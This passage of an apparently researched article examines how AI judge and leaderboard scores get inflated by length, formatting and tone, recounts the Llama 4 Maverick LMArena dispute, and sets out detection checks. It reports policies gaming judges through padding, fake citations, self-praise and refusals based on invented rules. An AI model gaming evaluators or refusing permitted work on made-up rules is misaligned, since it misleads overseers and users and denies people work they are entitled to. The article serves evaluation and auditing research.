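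The second column of the table shows how often the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, picked the correct answer when two instructions led to different answers.

| Problems | Judge picks correct answer | Accuracy, no added instructions | Accuracy, chosen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is telling the truth | 85% | 76.6% | 94.2% |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 89% | 49.9% | 64.1% |
| Recognizing geometric shapes | 59% | 43.4% | 59.8% |

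Style cannot explain these gains, because only the final answer counts. On the geometric problems, where the judge did little better than guessing, a rival method beat the new one, reaching 65.0%. Replacing the judge with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which picked the correct answer 87% of the time, put the new method ahead.

In Wang's experiment, by contrast, training against judges did little to improve accuracy and often lowered it. Part of the reason may be that the search here only chose among a limited number of written instructions and did not retrain the model that answered the questions, so there was less opportunity to learn how to mislead the judge.

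The same researchers also tested whether people agreed with the judge, using another set of questions that were not multiple-choice. Ten graduate students compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them, and on average 87% of them sided with the judge. The researchers used only 20 pairs, all chosen because the judge had scored the two answers differently, so the figure leaves out cases in which people saw a difference but the judge did not. The paper also does not report how often the students preferred the new method's answers, so the 87% does not show whether they thought the method improved the answers.

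### Length and formatting in human votes

Human voters reward some of the stylistic qualities that judges reward. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measured this on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS, a research group, ran at the time. The site's ordinary ranking uses a Bradley-Terry model, in which each model has a strength β and the probability that model A beats model B is logistic(β_A − β_B). To separate style from strength, LMSYS added four features:

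P(A beats B) = logistic( (β_A − β_B) + γ · z )

Here z holds the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ is how much each difference affects the vote. LMSYS fitted β and γ together, using the votes on all the models.

Each difference starts as a proportion, (a − b) / (a + b), where a and b are the two answers' lengths or counts. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then put the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients could be compared:

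| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects votes the most. If the scale is in standard deviations, as is common, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56.2% of votes between equally strong models, while a similar difference in lists would win 50.8%. The coefficients for formatting are larger when the regression leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

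Removing the estimated effect of style changed many models' ranks. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Usual rank | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first. The small coefficients for formatting can still move a model several places if its style is unusual enough. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* noted that model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks in an Interconnects newsletter article published while its high rank was puzzling observers. The article also found that Claude refused too many requests. The regression has no feature for refusals, so any votes Claude lost by refusing still lower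 its estimated strength.

The adjusted ranking may not be a better measure of quality because, like AlpacaEval's length correction, it may discount real merit along with length. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational and gives the example of a solution that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning.

These coefficients also help estimate how much of a judge's preference for length is inflation. Suppose a judge gave length a weight of 0.6 on the same scale. If the coefficients reflect causal effects, lengthening an answer by one standard deviation would raise its win rate from 50% to 64.6% with the judge and to 56.2% with people. Only the difference of 8.4 points would be inflation. Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six of their judges valued length less than people do, in which case longer answers would not inflate scores.

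Later, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added two variables to the analysis, the number of emoji in each answer and its emotional tone, from very negative to very positive. With these included, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. That version of Maverick was already the subject of a public dispute.

### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

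On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, by then known as LMArena, for an "experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the one Meta had released.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes LMArena's response. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as it expected developers to, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to add the public version to the site, and said it was changing its policies.

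A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants," according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The article notes that the submission did not explicitly break the site's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained its models on benchmark test questions.

In the published contests, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version fell from second to fifth under style control. The public version lacked this expressive style and ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, once LMArena had added it to the leaderboard. Length and formatting alone therefore probably don't explain the whole gap between the two versions. Tone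 and emoji, which the original style control did not include, may explain some of the rest.

People, not a model judge, cast these votes, and they preferred the experimental version's answers. Its score was not inflated as a measure of human preference, but it was misleading because many people took it as a measure of the model they could download.

It is less clear whether the voters chose well. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reviewer who read the published contests was surprised that people consistently preferred answers that were often wrong and too wordy. This is one reader's impression, not backed by a count of the errors. Fact-checkers could test it by grading both answers in each contest without seeing the vote.

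A few weeks later, 404 Media reported that researchers from Cohere, Stanford, MIT and other universities had argued that the site's leaderboard made some models look better than they were. One disputed practice was testing many versions of a model before release. Every score contains some random error, so the highest of many scores is likely to be too high. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that such testing adds only about 11 points to a score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. Eleven points correspond to an expected win rate of about 51.6% against an equally strong model.

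Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. This claim is hard to reconcile with Arena's own analysis of style, unless a more appealing style counts as a substantial improvement.

### Human preference and the reader's interest

A judge's score alone is not enough to distinguish three cases. The judge may favor a quality that people don't, as Command R+ seems to have done with the layout of Command R7B's math answers. People may favor the quality too, as they did with the detailed answers that Hu and colleagues tested. Or people and the judge may both favor something that leaves the reader worse off, such as an invented feature in a sales pitch. If human preference is the standard, a quality inflates scores only when the judge favors it more strongly than people do. The invented feature inflates scores only if the standard is accuracy.

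In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and model judges compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Adding human ratings to a judge's scores therefore does not guarantee that the preferred answer is the more accurate one, especially if the raters do not check the facts.

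People also disagree about what they like. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary analysis of votes on the site, found that voters generally preferred models with better benchmark results, but that their tastes differed mainly over style, such as wordiness, tone and formatting. A developer who tunes a model's style to win more votes may please the majority while making the answers less appealing to everyone else. In El and Zou's survey, respondents still chose the untrained model's pitches 44% of the time.

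## How inflated scores can be detected

Detecting inflation requires a second measurement of the same responses that does not depend on the judge's preferences. If the standard is human preference, the most direct measurement is to ask people. Cheaper checks look for signs of tuning in the text, or compare the judge's scores with other judges' scores, with correct answers, or with the same judge's scores for altered responses. Each of these checks misses some kinds of inflation.

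### Fresh, blind human ratings

People have to rate the tuned responses themselves, without knowing which version wrote which response.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of why results for earlier responses are not enough. They had ten AI agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each train an assistant from the same base model. They scored the assistants on 20 benchmarks and collected blind votes online and at a conference. Scores on WildBench, a judge-scored benchmark, had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. The agents then had three more days to improve their assistants using the votes. Changes in benchmark results showed no clear relationship with changes in human ratings, with a correlation of −0.19. That figure combines 12 benchmarks, and with only ten models the true correlation could be from about −0.7 to 0.5. Still, a benchmark that ranks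 existing models well may not show whether people will like the next version better.

The number of comparisons needed to tell a human win rate p from 50% is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.25 is the variance of a vote that could equally go either way. For two possible win rates, this gives:

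- 60%: 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.10² = 196 comparisons
- 55%: 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 comparisons

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many comparisons. In the 2024 experiment with system messages, people judged 80 instructions. With that many comparisons, a test reliably detects only win rates of about 66% or more.

Small amounts of inflation are even harder to detect. Suppose the judge puts the new version's win rate at 60%. If people have no preference, about 200 human comparisons will usually reveal the gap. If people prefer the new version 57% of the time, detecting the 3-point gap takes nearly 2,200.

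The formula also assumes independent votes. If five people judge each pair and their votes correlate at 0.2, the required number of votes rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 196 to 353. Adding prompts is therefore usually a better use of money than adding raters per prompt. Some votes will be unusable. Huang and colleagues discarded 23% of their first-round votes, for reasons such as voting too quickly to have read both answers. At that rate, collecting about 256 votes would leave 196.

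If a developer claims that a model has become more accurate, the raters also have to check the facts.

### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

A developer who can afford only a few hundred human labels can combine them with thousands of verdicts from a judge. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, do this with control variates, an established statistical technique. The judge labels all n comparisons, and people label a random sample of k of them. The estimated human win rate is

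H_k − α · (J_k − J_n)

Here H_k is the human win rate in the sample, J_k is the judge's win rate in the same sample, and J_n is the judge's win rate over all comparisons. The coefficient α determines how strongly the judge's verdicts adjust the human win rate.

In an invented example, a judge labels 2,000 comparisons and gives the new version a 62% win rate. People label 200 of them and prefer the new version 52% of the time. The judge's win rate on those 200 is 66%, higher than its overall rate, so the human win rate on them is probably slightly high too. With α = 0.35, the corrected human win rate is 52 − 0.35 × (66 − 62) = 50.6%. The judge's 62% is about 11 points higher, and the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so some inflation is very likely.

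Even a badly biased judge doesn't bias this estimate. If the judge overrates every new response, J_k and J_n rise equally and their difference stays the same. Over many random samples, that difference averages zero, so the correction introduces no bias. It removes some of the random error that comes from which comparisons people happened to label.

The best value of α is the covariance between human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. This value reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, and reduces the number of human labels needed by the same fraction. Estimating α from the same labels introduces a bias that Zhou and colleagues found to be negligible.

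The savings in human labels are modest. On Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4's verdicts saved 12.2% of the labels on average, which would reduce 196 comparisons to 172. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on earlier votes about other models, saved 24.8%, which would reduce them to 147. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 saved 11.9% and the reward model saved 12.6%.

None of these tests used responses tuned to exploit the judge. Such tuning could weaken the correlation and reduce the saving, but the estimate would stay unbiased as long as people labeled a random sample of the tuned responses. Human labels for untuned responses can't ensure this.

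### Inspecting the text

Alazraki and colleagues tested two ways to detect responses that had been altered to raise a judge model's scores. The first was a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how unpredictable each run of ten tokens is and flags a response if any run exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 5% of Command R7B's usual responses. For the second, they asked 16 annotators who knew about the possible alterations to mark 400 responses as altered or not.

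| Command R7B's responses | Flagged by filter | Flagged by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | up to 5% | 12% |
| With trained instructions | 10% | 14% |
| Padded | 9% | 49% |
| Claim that most people approve | 7% | 100% |
| Fake book citation added | 12% | 96% |
| Draft followed by a polished version | 34% | 95% |
| Fixed adversarial phrase added | 96% | 97% |

The filter missed 90% of the responses written under trained instructions. The annotators flagged 14% of them, compared with 12% of the untouched responses. If the 400 responses were split equally among the seven kinds, that difference is a single response.

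Both methods work best when someone has added conspicuous text to a finished response. The trained instructions take effect before Command R7B starts writing, so the model produces its ordinary text, perhaps with more headers. The two methods can disagree about padding, because people often notice that a response is wordy, but wordy text can be very predictable.

The filter flagged responses from trained instructions about twice as often as usual ones, a difference that might become noticeable over thousands of responses. But an auditor would need the same model's usual responses to know that a 5% flag rate was normal, because models differ in how predictably they write.

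Even a perfect detector of altered text would not measure how much the alterations inflated the score. The annotators flagged about half of the padded responses, although padding had barely changed the training judge's score. Inspecting responses is more useful for finding text that subverts the judging procedure, such as refusals based on invented rules.

### Style control

Comparing a model's scores with and without style control is a cheap way to find out whether a gain depends on length or formatting.

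Li and colleagues, who created Arena-Hard, tested the correction by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

| Instruction | Raw score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Chatty tone | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking for detail added 9 points to the raw score but lowered the corrected one by about 2. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot raise the corrected score by manipulating length or markdown. However, extra markdown left the raw score almost unchanged while lowering the corrected score by nearly 7 points, so the correction subtracted points for a gain that the markdown had not produced.

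It is less clear whether style control brings Arena-Hard closer to human rankings. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that it raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.949 to 0.986 across 20 models. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ran a similar comparison with 23 models, many of them newer. Arena-Hard's correlation fell from 0.905 to 0.882 with style control, and AlpacaEval's fell from 0.761 to 0.746 with length correction. Differences this small may be noise, but neither correction raised the correlation in this comparison.

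The correction can mislead. In the later comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku placed eighth of the 23 models both in people's rankings and on raw Arena-Hard scores, but with style control it rose to second on Arena-Hard.

Both studies used a human ranking with style control already applied, so they test whether the judge agrees with people after adjusting for length and formatting. Which responses people prefer overall is a separate question. In Huang and colleagues' first round of votes, people rated Nvidia's own assistant at 1,182 and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra at 1,161. After style control, the ratings were 1,095 and 1,094. The correction makes the two assistants look nearly equal, although people may still prefer the style of Nvidia's.

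The size of the correction also depends on who votes and what they read. The coefficient for lists was 0.294 in those first-round votes and 0.031 in Chatbot Arena's 2024 analysis. The coefficient for length was 0.169 in the first round and 0.394 in the second, with wide margins of error. An auditor should therefore be cautious about applying coefficients from one set of votes to another.

Style control also barely reduced the gains from the stylistic edits in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, so a score that stays high after style control may still be inflated.

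### Other judges and panels

An auditor can detect this tuning with a second judge that lacks the preference the responses exploit. Both judges score responses from before and after tuning, and the auditor compares their gains rather than their absolute scores, because some judges are stricter than others. If the score rises only with the judge that the developer optimized against, the gain probably comes from that judge's particular preferences.

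A gain that transfers to other judges is harder to interpret because those judges may share the preference that produced it. This seems to have happened with Command R7B's answers.

A score averaged across a panel of judges can still be inflated. Suppose adding headers raises a response's grade by 0.6 points with one judge, 0.5 with another and 0.1 with a third. The panel's average then rises by 0.4 points. An auditor should therefore check each judge's gain as well as the average.

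Panels of judges can still improve a ranking. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard rankings from different judges with human rankings. The rank correlation was 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo alone, 0.952 for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone and 0.965 for the two together. Combining them also reduced each judge's bias toward models from its own family. The choice of judges matters, since Claude 3 Opus reached only 0.770 and Llama 3 70B only 0.705.

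*Auto-Arena* (2024) adds a discussion among the judges before the final verdict. Across nine models, this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.883 to 0.917, which is equivalent to correcting two swaps between neighbors in the ranking. Neither of these tests included responses tuned to raise a score. They therefore show that panels can rank ordinary models better, but not that panels resist inflation.

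A panel of judges should at least draw on several model families. Liu, Liu and Cohan built a benchmark that ranks models by how well they reproduce a strong model's verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked tenth when the verdicts came from GPT-4o and first when they came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked in the top two both times, so its rank depended less on the choice of judge.

### Known answers

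If a judge gives a model higher scores on mathematics or factual questions, a program can often check whether more of the model's answers are correct. Style doesn't directly affect the result as long as the program can find the final answer. The discrepancy in Command R7B's math score was found this way.

A drop in benchmark scores does not always mean that a model knows less. One assistant in the study by Huang and colleagues, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, lost 18 points on the study's combined benchmark measure between the two rounds. Most of the loss came from answers that no longer ended in the format the scoring programs required. Auditors should therefore read some of the failed answers before concluding that the model has lost knowledge.

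A change in accuracy can also go undetected when the question set is small. Detecting a 5-point difference near 50% accuracy takes about 1,570 questions per version, based on the same kind of calculation as for human votes. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces that number. The 40 math and reasoning replies in MT-Bench are far too few to detect a difference of this size.

Correctness on one subject is a poor substitute for human preference. Voters in *RSI Arena* ranked the assistant with the best score on a 2026 mathematics competition eighth of ten. Some tests scored by a program match human preferences more closely. IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, had a correlation of 0.919 with the human ranking of the 23 models that Liu, Liu and Cohan compared. The correlation for Arena-Hard, which needs a language-model judge, was 0.905. Averaging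 each model's ranks on the two tests raised the correlation to 0.946.

IFEval might therefore be useful alongside a judge-scored benchmark. If a model's score rises on Arena-Hard but stays flat or falls on IFEval, the gain deserves a closer look. However, the correlations come from ordinary models, and a developer could also train specifically for IFEval.

### Deliberate changes in length or format

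An auditor can test whether formatting raised a model's scores by stripping headings, bold text and list markers from the responses it gave before and after tuning, then having the judge score both sets again. If the gain disappears, formatting probably caused it.

Length is harder to isolate, because shortening a response usually also removes information. When a language model does the shortening, it may also change the tone or correct mistakes. As a control, the same model can rewrite other copies of the responses without changing their length. Any change in score that also appears in the control comes from the rewriting.

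This check tests causation directly, whereas style control relies on correlations. But the check covers only the features the auditor thinks to change. It also measures the judge's preference without showing whether people share it. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive human votes.

The assistant that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained in that study shows why a sudden change in length needs further investigation. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens between the two rounds. Even with style control, its expected share of human votes against Nvidia's assistant rose from about 23% to 45%. The very short answers had probably left out things people wanted, so an auditor would have been wrong to attribute the whole gain to padding.

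### Training curves and a held-out judge

During training, a developer can save copies of the policy at regular intervals and have a held-out judge, which is not used for the reward, score each copy on the same prompts. A widening gap between the training judge's scores and the held-out judge's scores suggests that the policy has begun to exploit the training judge. In the medical training by Yang and colleagues, this comparison showed when the held-out score began to fall.

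Comparing only the final policy with the original can miss this pattern, because the final policy may still score higher with both judges. The curves also show which earlier copy to keep. Scoring 20 saved copies would cost about $400 at Arena-Hard's 2024 price of roughly $20 per model.

The held-out judge should come from a different model family than the first judge and not have supplied its training data. Otherwise the two may share weaknesses. Even an apparently independent judge can be misled, as GPT-4.1 was by the policies that praised their own answers. A sudden late rise in both scores can mean that the policy has found a strategy that misleads both judges, so it is another reason to read the responses.

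### An order for the checks

A developer can start with the cheapest checks and use the results to decide where to look next.

1. **Count and read.** A program can compare length and formatting before and after tuning, and a person can read 50 or 100 responses in a few hours. Reading exposed the refusals based on invented rules, but it did not identify responses written under trained instructions.
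2. **Run tests with known answers.** These need no judge, and they have exposed gaps in several experiments with tuned models. If the developer claims better knowledge or accuracy, they may settle the question.
3. **Remove formatting and score again.** This costs about as much as the original evaluation. The study of preference leakage tested a version of this step, but Alazraki and colleagues did not try it on Command R7B's answers. Style control is cheaper because it reuses existing verdicts, but its record is mixed.
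4. **Use judges from other families.** This multiplies the cost by the number of judges, and by the number of saved copies if the developer also wants training curves. It worked in Yang and colleagues' medical training and failed to expose Command R7B's inflated score.
5. **Collect blind human comparisons.** At five minutes each, 196 comparisons take about 16 hours of raters' time and 784 take about 65. Researchers have tested the control-variate correction on ordinary responses, where it reduced these numbers slightly.

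A discrepancy at any of the first four steps is a reason to move to human ratings sooner. Even if the new version passes all four, human ratings are still necessary if the developer claims that people will prefer it. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but apparently nobody has run the full sequence on models whose inflation was already known, so it is uncertain how much inflation the sequence would detect.
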